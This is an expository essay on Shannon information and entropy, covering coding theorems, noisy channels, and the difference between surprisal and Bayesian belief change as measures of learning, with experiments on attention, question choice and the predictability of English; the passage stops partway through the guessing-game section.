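# Shannon information as a measure of learning from a message, and its limits for the study of minds

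## How Shannon measures the information in a message

Information theory is the mathematical study of how to measure, store and transmit information. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded it in 1948 with an article about telegraphs, telephones and radio. Its central idea is that the less predictable a message is to its recipient, the more information it carries. Shannon devised a formula that measures this information in units called bits, and proved that the result determines how far an engineer can compress a message and how fast a line can carry it.

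Psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers soon borrowed the measure, and some took it to show how much a person learns from a message. Whether it can measure learning depends on what the number counts.

### The communication problem

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described a communication system with five parts. An information source produces a message. A transmitter turns the message into a signal, which travels through a channel, such as a pair of wires or a beam of light. A receiver reconstructs the message from the signal for the destination, a person or a machine. The engineering problem is to reproduce the message at the destination, exactly or approximately. The source selects the message from a set of possible ones, and the system has to work for all of them because the engineer does not know in advance which one the source will select.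 Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to this problem.

Later writers often merge the last two parts and use "receiver" to mean whoever gets the message. The receiver knows the set of possible messages and gives each a probability before any message arrives, and these probabilities are the receiver's model.

Twenty years before Shannon's paper, another Bell engineer, Ralph Hartley, tried to measure information without using probabilities. In *Transmission of Information*, Hartley (1928) wanted a measure based on physical rather than psychological considerations. The Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley* reproduces his example, the sentence "Apples are red". The first word eliminates other fruit and all other objects, the second directs attention to some property of apples, and the third eliminates the other colours. If communication works by eliminating alternatives,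 the obvious way to measure information is to count the alternatives.

With s symbols to choose from and n selections in a row, there are sⁿ possible sequences. In the passage headed *Quantitative Expression for Information*, Hartley explains why this count will not do as it stands. It grows exponentially, so each selection would add more information than the one before, whereas a telegraph operator finds the second ten-word message no harder to send than the first. He therefore required that information grow in proportion to the number of selections, and that two systems with equally many possible sequences carry equal amounts. Together these conditions lead to a logarithm:

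H = n log s

Each character in the Baudot telegraph code, for example, takes five selections between two current values, so it carries 5 log 2 units of information. A hundred characters carry 500 log 2 units.

Hartley's formula leaves out how likely each symbol is. *Information*, an article in the online mathematics magazine Plus, calls it a major flaw that an E counts for as much as a Q. Hartley did mention letter frequencies, but only as a restriction on the operator, who cannot pick the long characters too often without exceeding the allotted transmission time. He also noticed that a single "yes" or "no" at the end of a long discussion may have extraordinary significance, but he treated such cases as exceptions and wanted a measure independent of "psychological factors". Cherry (1951), in *A History of the Theory of Information*, presents the statistical theory of Shannon and the mathematician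 Norbert Wiener as a logical extension of Hartley's work. That seems right, because Shannon kept the logarithm and took the symbols' probabilities into account.

### Surprisal

Suppose a receiver gives some outcome the probability p. The surprisal of that outcome, which is the information it carries for this receiver, is

log₂(1/p) bits.

An outcome with probability 1/2 carries one bit, an outcome with probability 1/4 carries two, and one with probability 1/1024 carries ten. An outcome the receiver was certain of carries zero bits. Hartley's measure for a single selection is the special case in which all n outcomes are equally likely, so p = 1/n and the surprisal is log₂ n.

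Many functions grow as p shrinks, but the logarithm also makes the information from separate sources add. People who receive two books would like to say that they have received twice as much as from one, so the measure for a pair should be the sum of the measures for its parts. Schneider illustrates this in a primer on information theory with two devices, one that produces one of three symbols and another that produces one of two. Together they have six possible combinations. Three and two do not sum to six, but their logarithms do sum to the logarithm of six, since log₂ 3 is about 1.585, log₂ 2 is 1, and log₂ 6 is about 2.585.

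The surprisals of independent messages add even when the messages have unequal probabilities. If the probabilities are p and q, the probability of receiving both messages is pq, and log₂(1/pq) = log₂(1/p) + log₂(1/q). Up to a constant factor, the logarithm is the only continuous function that turns products into sums. When the messages are not independent, their surprisals still add if the second is calculated from the probability of the second message given the first. An English reader who has just seen a Q gives U a probability near 1, so the U adds almost no information.

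Shannon also had practical reasons for using a logarithm. Adding a relay, a switch with two stable positions, to a bank of relays doubles the number of states the bank can be in, and so adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number. He thought two punched cards should have twice the storage capacity of one, and a logarithmic measure gives that result. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey, and base 10 gives decimal digits, each worth about 3.32 bits.

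### Entropy, and a source with four symbols

Surprisal belongs to one outcome. An engineer who must build a system before any message exists needs a figure for the source as a whole, and Shannon's figure is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Shannon called this the entropy of the source. One of his examples is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each chosen independently.

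| Symbol | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Contribution to the average | Code word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 111 |

The contributions add up to 1.75 bits per symbol. Four equally likely symbols would have given 2 bits, the maximum for any source with four symbols.

The last column shows what the 1.75 means in practice. A plain code would give every letter two binary digits: 00, 01, 10, 11. Shannon's code gives the common letter a short word and the rare ones long words, each exactly as long as the letter's surprisal. No word in the list begins another, so a message needs no separators. ABAD becomes 0100111, which can only be read as 0, 10, 0, 111. That is seven digits for four letters, or 1.75 each, compared with eight in the plain code. Shannon's code uses fewer digits only on average.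 ABAD contains the letters in nearly their expected proportions, but DDDD would take twelve digits, four more than in the plain code.

Zeros and ones also occur equally often and independently in the coded stream, so each binary digit carries a full bit and a second round of coding would not shorten the stream.

Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and it rises as the probabilities become more equal. It can be low even when some outcomes are very surprising. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, although each tail carries 3.32 bits.

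### Why this formula and not another

Shannon supported the formula with a theorem. Suppose there is some measure of uncertainty H for a set of probabilities. He thought it reasonable to ask three things of it:

1. H should change continuously as the probabilities change.
2. When all n outcomes are equally likely, H should increase with n.
3. Making a choice in two stages should leave the total unchanged: H for the whole choice equals H for the first stage plus H for each possible second stage, multiplied by the probability that this second stage is needed.

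Shannon illustrates the third requirement with outcomes that have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among all three in a single step, or toss a fair coin to decide between the first outcome and the other two, and then, half the time, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The uncertainty should be the same either way, and Shannon's formula gives about 1.46 bits for both. Hartley's logarithm of the number of alternatives does not meet this requirement. It gives log₂ 3, or 1.585, for the single step and 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 for the two steps.

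The proof that only one form satisfies all three requirements starts with equally likely outcomes, where A(n) is the uncertainty of a choice among n of them. A choice among sᵐ outcomes can be split into m successive choices among s, just as choosing one of a thousand three-digit strings is the same as choosing three digits. By the third requirement, A(sᵐ) = m A(s).

For any two numbers of outcomes s and t, and any n, however large, there is some m for which tⁿ lies between sᵐ and sᵐ⁺¹. Taking logarithms shows that log t / log s lies between m/n and (m+1)/n. By the second requirement, A(tⁿ) lies between A(sᵐ) and A(sᵐ⁺¹), and dividing by n A(s) shows that A(t)/A(s) lies between the same two fractions. The two ratios therefore differ by at most 1/n. Since n can be as large as we like, they must be equal, so A(n) = K log n for some positive constant K.

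For unequal probabilities, the four-letter source shows the trick. Put eight balls in a bag, four marked A, two marked B, one C and one D. Drawing a ball is a choice among eight equally likely outcomes, with uncertainty K log 8. The same draw also splits into two stages: first the letter, whose uncertainty H is the unknown, and then which ball among those with that letter. The second stage has uncertainty K log 4 half the time, K log 2 a quarter of the time, and none if the letter is C or D. By the third requirement

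K log 8 = H + ½ K log 4 + ¼ K log 2.

With base-2 logarithms and K = 1, this becomes 3 = H + 1.25, so H is 1.75, as before. The same argument gives H = −K Σ p log p for any set of probabilities that are fractions. Fractions can approximate all other probabilities as closely as we like, so the first requirement, continuity, extends the formula to them. The constant K only sets the unit. Shannon pointed out that the formula has the same form as one for entropy in statistical mechanics.

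The theorem proves that anyone who accepts the three requirements must accept the formula. The result depends mostly on the third, which makes the total the same whatever stages the answer arrives in. That is reasonable for a telegraph line, but someone who cared about how long each stage takes to work through, or how much depends on it, would have reason to reject this requirement. Shannon wrote that his theory in no way needed the theorem, that it lent his definitions "a certain plausibility", and that their real justification lay in what followed from them.

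### The source coding theorem

Entropy limits how far a source's messages can be compressed. Suppose a source has entropy H bits per symbol and a noiseless channel can carry C bits per second. Shannon proved that suitable coding can transmit the source's symbols at any average rate below C/H symbols per second, and that no coding can exceed C/H. The average number of binary digits per symbol can therefore be as close to H as one likes, but never below H.

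Messages of 1,000 letters from the four-letter source show why. There are 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰⁰, possible messages, but the source will almost always produce one with about 500 As, 250 Bs, 125 Cs and 125 Ds. Any message with those proportions has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁷⁵⁰. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, there are only about 2¹⁷⁵⁰ such messages, and about 1,750 binary digits are enough to give each one its own label. The remaining messages can have longer labels with little effect on the average, because their total probability shrinks towards zero as messages get longer. Much shorter labels would not work, because 1,700 digits would provide labels for only about one in 2⁵⁰ of the typical messages.

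Shannon also gave a method for constructing the code words. He listed the messages from most to least probable, and for each one added up the probabilities of all those above it. He then wrote that sum as a binary fraction, keeping as many digits after the point as the message's surprisal, rounded up to a whole number. For A, B, C and D the sums are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. In binary, to 1, 2, 3 and 3 places, these are .0, .10, .110 and .111, and the digits after the point are the code words in the table.

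The code's average length equals the entropy there because every surprisal is a whole number. Usually they are not, as with a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Coding one toss at a time takes one digit per toss, more than double the entropy of 0.47. Coding tosses in pairs takes fewer digits. The four pairs have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 then average 1.29 digits per pair, or about 0.65 per toss. Longer blocks come closer still to the entropy. Shannon showed that with blocks of N symbols, rounding adds less than 1/N of a digit per symbol. Longer blocks also mean more delay, since the transmitter has to wait for the whole block.

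If a source's symbols depend on one another, as the letters of a language do, the theorem holds with the entropy rate in place of H. The entropy rate is the average surprisal of a symbol in a long sequence, given all the symbols before it.

Many formulas give a high number for unpredictable sources and a low one for predictable sources. Shannon's entropy also gives the average number of binary digits a message will need under the best possible coding, and so how long it will take to send over a given line. Anyone can test this by trying to build a better code.

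### Noise

Real channels introduce errors, so the receiver remains partly uncertain about what was sent even after the signal arrives. If X is what the transmitter sent and Y is what the receiver got, the conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains when Y is known, averaged over the possible values of Y. Shannon called it the equivocation.

Shannon considers a channel that carries 1,000 binary digits per second, with zeros and ones equally likely and noise that flips one digit in a hundred at random. The channel transmits less than the 990 bits per second left after subtracting the ten expected errors, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. The problem with this subtraction is clearer when the noise is so heavy that the output has nothing to do with the input. Half the digits would still match by luck, so the subtraction would give 500 bits per second,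 even though the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

The conditional entropy gives the proper correction. On receiving a 0, the receiver gives probability 0.99 to a 0 having been sent and 0.01 to a 1, and likewise in reverse for a received 1. The remaining uncertainty is

−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits per digit,

or 81 bits per second, so 919 bits per second get through. Shannon gave the 81 a concrete sense as well. Imagine an observer who sees both what went in and what came out, and who may send corrections along a second line. He proved that a second line of 81 bits per second is just enough to repair all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and that anything less will fail.

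The quantity that came to 919 is the mutual information between X and Y, the average reduction in uncertainty about one from observing the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Mutual information is symmetric, so the output provides as much information about the input as the input does about the output, and it is zero when the two are independent. It is never negative, but only because it is an average. A single observation can leave the receiver more uncertain than before. Suppose the sender transmits 0 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise, and the channel flips one digit in ten at random. The receiver's uncertainty is 0.47 bits at first. If a 1 arrives, it is equally likely to be a genuine 1 or a corrupted 0, so the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. But a 1 arrives only 18% of the time, and a 0 reduces the uncertainty to about 0.1 bits. On average, the uncertainty falls from 0.47 to 0.26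 bits.

Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information any source can achieve. For the channel with 1% errors, the best source sends zeros and ones equally often, so the capacity is 0.919 bits per digit, or 919 bits per second.

Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, there are codes that make errors as rare as one likes without lowering the rate. This is surprising because simple repetition reduces errors only by slowing transmission. If the sender transmits every digit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the error rate drops from 1% to about 0.03%, but the line carries only a third as many message digits. Pushing errors towards zero this way would push the rate towards zero too. Above capacity, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare, and the equivocation is at least as large as the amount by which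 the rate exceeds capacity.

Shannon's proof averages the error rate over a large collection of random codes and concludes that at least one of them must do as well as the average. It does not produce that code, and Shannon admitted that following the proof to build one would be impractical. He did give one example of an explicit code, which he credited to R. Hamming. Digits are sent in blocks of seven, and the noise either leaves a block alone or flips exactly one digit, with all eight possibilities equally likely. Identifying which of the eight occurred takes three bits, so at most four of the seven digits can carry the message. Hamming's code reaches that limit. The other three digits are parity checks, and the pattern of failed checks, read as a binary number, gives the position of the wrong digit, or zero if there was no error.

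### The same string for different receivers

All of these quantities are calculated from probabilities that depend on what the receiver knows or believes, so the same string can carry different amounts of information for different receivers. For a receiver who knows the probabilities of the four-letter source, each D has probability 1/8 and the string DDDD carries 12 bits. For one who knows only that there are four letters and treats them as equally likely, it carries 8 bits. For one who has the probabilities backwards, with D at 1/2, C at 1/4 and the others at 1/8, it carries 4 bits. For one who already knows what the string will be, it carries none.

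Over a long run, a receiver with a bad model of the source averages more bits per letter. The first receiver averages 1.75, which is the source's entropy. The second, who assumed nothing about the frequencies, averages 2. The third, who did so well on DDDD, averages 2.625. These averages are also the code lengths per letter that each receiver would need with a code fitted to his or her own model, and no model can bring the average below the source's entropy.

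Shannon's own example is the digits of π. A machine that computes them leaves nothing to chance, so its entropy is zero. No channel is necessary, because a second machine at the far end could compute the same digits. If that is impractical, an engineer can ignore what is known about the sequence and treat it as a string of random digits, each needing about 3.32 bits. Each figure is correct under its own assumptions. Shannon observed that the same choice arises with English, where a designer can choose to use only the letter frequencies.

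The measure's dependence on assumed probabilities does little harm in engineering, because the designer measures the frequencies of the source and builds the same table of probabilities into the equipment at both ends. A person opening a letter has no such table, so any figure in bits for what the letter contained rests on probabilities that someone has estimated or assumed for the reader.

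## Surprise is not the same as learning

Someone who opens a letter usually wants to find something out, such as whether an application succeeded. The words are evidence about that, but their surprisal measures only how improbable they were. In *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review of seventy years of attempts to apply Shannon's theory to thinking, Sayood (2018) describes another mismatch, which is that information theory deals with whole ensembles of messages while the study of cognition deals with a particular one. Measuring learning therefore requires a question the receiver wants to answer and a way to score a single symbol by its effect on the answer.

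### One toss of an unfamiliar coin

Suppose a receiver has a coin that is either fair or biased to land heads nine times in ten. The receiver gives probability 0.9 to the coin being biased, tosses it once, and sees tails.

The overall probability of tails was 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, so the surprisal is log₂(1/0.14), or 2.84 bits. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence, gives the receiver's new beliefs. The probability that the coin is biased drops from 0.9 to 0.09/0.14, or about 0.64, and the probability that it is fair rises from 0.1 to about 0.36. Statisticians call the beliefs before the evidence the prior and the beliefs after it the posterior.

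One way to score this change is to subtract the entropies:

fall in uncertainty = H(prior) − H(posterior).

The entropy of the prior is 0.47 bits and that of the posterior is 0.94, so the receiver's uncertainty about the coin has risen by 0.47 bits. Another way is to compare the two sets of beliefs hypothesis by hypothesis. If p(h) is the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and p(h|x) its probability after the symbol x, then

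belief change = Σ p(h|x) log₂ [p(h|x) / p(h)].

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior. It is zero if the beliefs don't change and positive if they do. For the tail it is 0.64 log₂(0.64/0.9) + 0.36 log₂(0.36/0.1), or 0.34 bits.

The receiver is less certain than before but may well be closer to the truth. If the coin is fair, the tail has raised the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.36, and two more tails would raise it to 0.74 and then 0.93. If the coin is biased, the tail has moved the receiver away from the truth. The belief change is 0.34 bits in both cases, because the formula does not depend on which hypothesis is true.

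Each toss of a coin known to be fair has a surprisal of one bit, so a thousand tosses total a thousand bits. The receiver finds out how each toss landed but learns nothing about the coin, since the posterior for its bias always equals the prior.

By Bayes' theorem, the logarithm in the formula for each hypothesis equals the symbol's surprisal for this receiver minus its surprisal for someone who knew that the hypothesis was true. A tail carries 3.32 bits for someone who knows that the coin is biased and 1 bit for someone who knows that it is fair. The average of these, weighted by the posterior, is 2.49 bits. Subtracting it from the receiver's surprisal of 2.84 bits gives a belief change of 0.34 bits (calculated before rounding). Because this average can't be negative, the belief change from a symbol can never exceed its surprisal, but it can be much less.

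| Outcome | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Fall in uncertainty (bits) | Belief change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.14 | 2.84 | −0.47 | 0.34 |
| Heads | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the bottom row the fall in uncertainty and the belief change agree, at 0.062 bits, and this average is the mutual information between the toss and the coin. The agreement is general. Belief change can also be written as

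Σ p(h|x) log₂ [1/p(h)] − H(posterior),

so it differs from the fall in uncertainty only because it weights the prior surprisals of the hypotheses by their posterior probabilities, where H(prior) weights them by their prior ones. Averaged over all the symbols that might arrive, the posterior probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability, and the difference disappears.

### Scoring a single symbol

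The two scores also agree for a single symbol if the receiver starts with no preference among the hypotheses. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* gives the example of a doctor who considers four diagnoses equally likely. After the patient reports chest pain on exertion, the probabilities become 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.36, a gain of 0.64 bits, and the belief change is also 0.64 bits.

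Suppose a later test moves the 0.70 to a different diagnosis and leaves 0.10 on each of the others. The entropy is still 1.36 bits, so by that score the test achieved nothing, but the belief change is 1.68 bits and the doctor would now treat a different illness.

Neuroscientists had to choose between these scores when they asked how much a single response of a nerve cell reveals about the stimulus that caused it. Deweese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, argued that belief change, the definition in common use at the time, has a serious flaw because the amounts from successive observations do not sum to the total. For example, the first of two tails in a row produces a belief change of 0.34 bits and the second, starting from the new beliefs, produces 0.43, for a sum of 0.77. Someone who saw both at once would go from the same prior to the same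 posterior with a belief change of 1.65 bits.

Reductions in uncertainty add up across successive messages, because the entropy after the first message cancels out. The first tail raises uncertainty by 0.47 bits and the second lowers it by 0.11, so together they raise it by 0.36. Neuroscientists call the reduction in uncertainty from a symbol its specific information, and Deweese and Meister proved that it is the only measure of a symbol's information that adds in this way. The requirement that the same evidence give the same total, however it is divided, resembles Shannon's third condition on entropy.

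One drawback of specific information is that it can be negative. In *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, Bezzi (2018) gives the example of an idealised place cell, a nerve cell in a rat's brain that fires only when the rat is at one spot on a track. Bezzi applies the measure in reverse, asking how much being at a given spot reduces uncertainty about the firing. The cell is reliably silent everywhere else on the track, but its firing rate varies at its own spot, so that spot has the lowest specific information on the track, sometimes below zero. Measured by belief change, the same spot is the most informative, as one would expect of a cell that marks a place. Bezzi compares four definitions and finds that none has every property that makes mutual information convenient. He concludes that the right one depends on what the researcher wants to know.

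Belief change seems the better measure of learning when the question is how much a piece of evidence changed someone's views. The fall in uncertainty suits the narrower question of how much is left to find out.

### What an experiment is worth

Before the evidence arrives, we can only calculate averages, and the choice between the scores no longer matters. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Shannon's noisy channel to statistics on this basis. He treated the unknown quantity as the transmitted signal and the data as the received signal. The information in an experiment is how much it reduces uncertainty about the unknown quantity, averaged over the results the experimenter thinks possible.

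By this measure, one toss of the unfamiliar coin is worth 0.062 bits. Two tosses are worth 0.115 bits, slightly less than double, because the second partly repeats what the first showed. Tossing a coin already known to be fair is worth 0 bits, although its outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss can be. Lindley used the measure to compare and design experiments when the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

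Lindley noted that when a quantity varies continuously, the fall in uncertainty from a particular result depends on how the experimenter describes the quantity. For example, the same measurement of a square tile gives a different fall in uncertainty for the length of its side than for its area. Belief change is the same for both, and so is the fall in uncertainty averaged over all results.

### Television snow

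A television tuned to no station shows snow, a screen of random dots. Because the dots are unpredictable, snow has more Shannon information than any programme, yet nobody wants to watch it. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, calls this a well-known paradox and instead measures surprise by the distance between the observer's prior and posterior beliefs about which model describes the data. When the snow starts, the viewer expects pictures, so these beliefs change sharply. Within seconds the viewer has settled on a model of random dots, and each new frame then leaves the beliefs unchanged.

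Suppose a viewer sees a row of black and white dots one at a time, and at the start considers every share of white dots from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first dot has a surprisal of one bit and changes the viewer's beliefs by 0.28 bits. After a hundred dots, half of them white, the next dot still has a surprisal of one bit, but the belief change is only 0.007 bits. After a thousand dots, again half white, it is 0.0007 bits. Baldi proved for simple cases like this one that surprise in his sense shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples seen.

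The probabilities a receiver gives to the possible messages therefore do not determine what the receiver will learn. This viewer gives black and white the same probabilities for the first dot as a viewer who already knows the dots are evenly mixed. Only this viewer learns something from the dot, because the two have different beliefs about the source.

Baldi's 2002 formula averages over the prior instead of the posterior, which would give 0.25 bits for the tail rather than 0.34. He and Laurent Itti later used the formula for belief change given above and called it Bayesian surprise.

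In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi tested whether Bayesian surprise draws the eye. Eight people watched clips from a set of fifty, totaling just over 25 minutes, of street scenes, video games and television broadcasts. The analysis covered 10,192 saccades (quick jumps of the eyes between targets), with four viewers for each clip. For every clip, a program calculated six maps of the screen, each scoring locations by a different measure: contrast, edges, local entropy, motion, saliency (how far a location stands out as an outlier) or Bayesian surprise. The researchers then compared the scores where people looked with the scores at random places.

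Surprise predicted gaze best, nearly 20% better than saliency and 60% better than local entropy, the best of the maps that ignored change over time. About 72% of saccades landed on places more surprising than average, rising to 76%, 80% and 84% for targets on which two, three or all four viewers agreed. A light that keeps blinking on a still background remains an outlier but soon stops being surprising. A shower of randomly coloured dots also soon stops being surprising.

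The result is less direct evidence for belief change than it appears from the percentages. The beliefs were those of simulated detectors for features such as colour, orientation and motion, and Itti and Baldi did not model what the viewers themselves expected. The entropy map measured how varied the dots were within a small patch, not how improbable the patch was for the viewer. So the experiment shows that people look at places where simple features have just changed in an unexpected way, but it does not test surprisal against belief change for the same observer.

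More surprising events do not always hold attention for longer. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* reports that monkeys looked away soonest from events that were very predictable or very unexpected, a pattern already known in humans. The study scored events by surprisal. The pattern survived statistical controls when the model used only how often each event occurred, but disappeared when the model also used which event came before.

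### Which questions people ask

People can also choose their evidence, and Lindley's average predicts how they would choose if they wanted to remove as much uncertainty as possible. Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010), in *Experience matters*, tested this with 129 students who learned to sort pictures of plankton into two species. Each specimen had two features, and each feature had two forms, such as a yellow or black eye and a light or dark claw. Once the students had learned from feedback how the features were related to the species, the researchers covered both features and let them uncover only one before each guess.

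A computer search had picked probabilities that make theories of useful information disagree. In one condition, 70% of specimens belonged to species A. The two features are called the eye and the claw here. One form of the eye occurred in 24% of species B and never in A, and one form of the claw occurred in 57% of species A and never in B.

About 40% of the time, uncovering the claw proves that the specimen is an A, and otherwise it leaves the odds almost even. It removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty on average, while uncovering the eye removes 0.13. But A remains the best guess whatever the claw looks like, so a student who looks at it is right 70% of the time, the same as a student who looks at nothing. About 7% of the time, the eye proves that the specimen is a B. The student then changes the guess, which raises overall accuracy to 77%.

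Of the 28 students in this condition who mastered the task, 23 preferred the eye. Across their experiments, Nelson and colleagues found that the gain in the chance of a correct answer predicted choices better than the fall in uncertainty did. Choosing this way is sensible when only a correct guess counts. But the preference depended on experience. Students chose differently when the researchers stated the same probabilities in words and numbers.

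The fall in uncertainty better matches people's choices in another task, the Person Game, where a player must identify one face among, say, twenty by asking yes-or-no questions. People tend to ask about features that roughly half of the remaining faces share. A question that splits the twenty faces ten and ten removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while one about a feature that only one face has removes 0.29 bits on average. The chance of a correct guess straight afterwards is one in ten in both cases, so a player who cared only about the next guess would have no reason to prefer either question.

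Crupi, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition*, looked for one measure that fits both tasks. They used a family of entropies that includes Shannon's and has two adjustable numbers. One controls how little unlikely hypotheses count, and the other controls how much getting close to certainty counts. Some members of the family, though not Shannon's entropy, both match the plankton choices and favour even splits in the Person Game. But they found these members by searching the family for a fit to choices people had already made, with only eight plankton scenarios to fit, so the match needs a test on new problems.

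More recent experiments still use Lindley's average as the standard. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* uses it to score the questions that children and adults ask to identify hidden monsters. Both groups built new questions by reusing and recombining parts of old ones. In the task in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people choose which table to draw the next card from. The best strategy for the next draw is to pick the table with the largest expected fall in uncertainty, but that requires averaging over unseen cards, which may be too hard for the participants. A simpler rule is to pick the table they are currently more uncertain about. Both rules lead people towards uncertainty, but the participants sometimes approached it and sometimes avoided it.

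### Wrong models and unsettled ones

All these calculations assume that the truth is somewhere among the receiver's hypotheses. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p and the receiver believes the probabilities are q, the receiver's average surprisal is

−Σ p log₂ q = H(p) + Σ p log₂(p/q).

This quantity is the cross-entropy. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, now between the true probabilities and the believed ones, and it is the average surprisal added by a wrong model. For the four-letter source, it was 0.25 bits per letter for the receiver who treated the letters as equally likely, and 0.875 for the one who had the probabilities backwards. The same penalty applies to forecasters under the logarithmic score, which *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes as a way to grade probabilistic forecasts. The score is the logarithm of the probability that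 the forecaster gave to what then happened, so it is surprisal with the sign reversed.

A receiver who is certain that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, when it is actually fair, has an average surprisal of 1.74 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows the truth. Yet this receiver never learns, because evidence cannot shift a probability of 1, so the belief change is zero on every toss. The receiver's model predicts an average surprisal of only 0.47 bits, and the mismatch is a sign that the model is wrong, but only a receiver willing to doubt the model would act on it. Baldi gives the converse warning that data may stop being surprising even though the observer has not found a good model.

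A receiver who has no settled probabilities can spread belief over many models and shift it toward those that predict the data better. Someone who considers every bias of a coin equally likely should give heads the probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2) on each toss. Over a thousand tosses with 900 heads, the surprisals add up to about 474 bits, compared with 469 for someone who knew from the start that the coin lands heads nine times in ten, so not knowing the bias adds about five bits. Engineers use the same idea in universal codes, whose average length per symbol approaches the entropy of a source even when its probabilities are not known in advance.

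This works because the receiver could list the possible biases in advance. A person reading a letter may meet something they had never thought of, and so never assigned a probability. Such news can teach a great deal, but if we treat the missing probability as zero, the surprisal is infinite and Bayes' theorem requires dividing by zero, so there is no posterior from which to calculate a change in belief.

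## Redundancy and the predictability of English

A person opening a letter has no table of probabilities, but years of reading have taught that person which letters and words tend to follow which. Information theory measures the effect of such regularities as redundancy, the share of a source's maximum possible entropy that they remove:

redundancy = 1 − H/Hmax.

Here H is the entropy rate, and Hmax is the entropy the source would have if its symbols were independent and equally likely. The four-letter source has an entropy of 1.75 bits out of a possible 2, so its redundancy is 12.5%. The entropy rate of a language is much harder to find, because the next letter can depend on everything written before it.

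### Counting letters, pairs and words

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) defines the entropy rate as the limit of a series of approximations, F(N). Each F(N) is the average uncertainty about a letter when the N − 1 letters before it are known. Knowing more letters can't increase this average, so F(N) never rises as N grows. For English written with 26 letters and no spaces or punctuation, the series begins as follows.

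| What the receiver knows | Calculation | Bits per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Only the alphabet | log₂ 26 | 4.70 |
| Letter frequencies | −Σ p log₂ p | 4.14 |
| Also the previous letter | 7.70 − 4.14 | 3.56 |
| Also the two previous letters | 11.0 − 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Word frequencies | 11.82 / 4.5 | 2.62 |

The 7.70 in the third row is the entropy of a pair of letters. The first letter accounts for 4.14 bits of it, which leaves 3.56 for the second. The fourth row gives the same calculation for groups of three letters, but Shannon trusted it less because his table of three-letter groups covered only those inside words. It left out the WOW and OWO in TWO WORDS, so he had to estimate how often such groups occur.

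Nobody had published tables for longer groups, so Shannon turned to words. "The" makes up about 7.1% of English text and "of" about 3.4%, and in general the nth most common word has a probability of roughly 0.1/n, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The probabilities cannot follow this law forever, because their sum would grow without limit, so Shannon stopped at rank 8,727, where he calculated that they added up to 1. This gave him an entropy of 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 bits per letter for an average word length of 4.5 letters. Letters constrain one another more strongly within a word than across a gap between words, so he thought this figure was closer to F(5) or F(6) than to F(4.5).

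The sum contains an error. If the word of rank n has probability 0.1/n, the probabilities add up to 1 at about rank 12,400, and the entropy is then about 9.7 bits per word, or 2.2 per letter. The error makes English look less predictable than word frequencies alone imply.

Shannon extended the series to groups of eight letters and estimated the entropy of English at about 2.3 bits per letter, which implies a redundancy of about 50%. With ideal coding, a page of English would therefore fit on about half a page of the same 26 letters.

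### Why redundancy protects a message

Redundancy makes a message take longer to send, but it lets a reader detect and correct errors. If every string of letters were a sensible message, a misprint would turn one message into another, and the reader could not detect it. At 2.3 bits per letter, English has only about 2²³⁰ typical strings of 100 letters, out of 2⁴⁷⁰ possible ones. A misprint therefore usually produces a string that is not English, and the reader can look for the nearest string that is. Shannon pointed out that people do this whenever they correct proofs.

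Compression removes the redundancy that protects a message from errors. In the code for the four-letter source, ABAD becomes 0100111. If noise flips the first digit, the receiver gets 1100111 and reads it as 110, 0, 111, which is CAD. The receiver can't tell from CAD that there was an error. Engineers who compress a message often put redundancy back in a more useful form, as in Hamming's code, where three of every seven digits serve only to locate errors.

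The redundancy of English helps only a receiver who knows the language's regularities. Someone who can't read English could copy a misprinted text perfectly without suspecting an error.

### Guessing the next letter

English speakers implicitly know far more about the statistics of English than tables of three-letter groups contain. Shannon used a guessing game to draw on this knowledge. He picked a passage that the player had not seen, and the player guessed it one letter at a time. After a wrong guess, Shannon supplied the correct letter before the player went on. The space counted as a letter, so there were 27 symbols.

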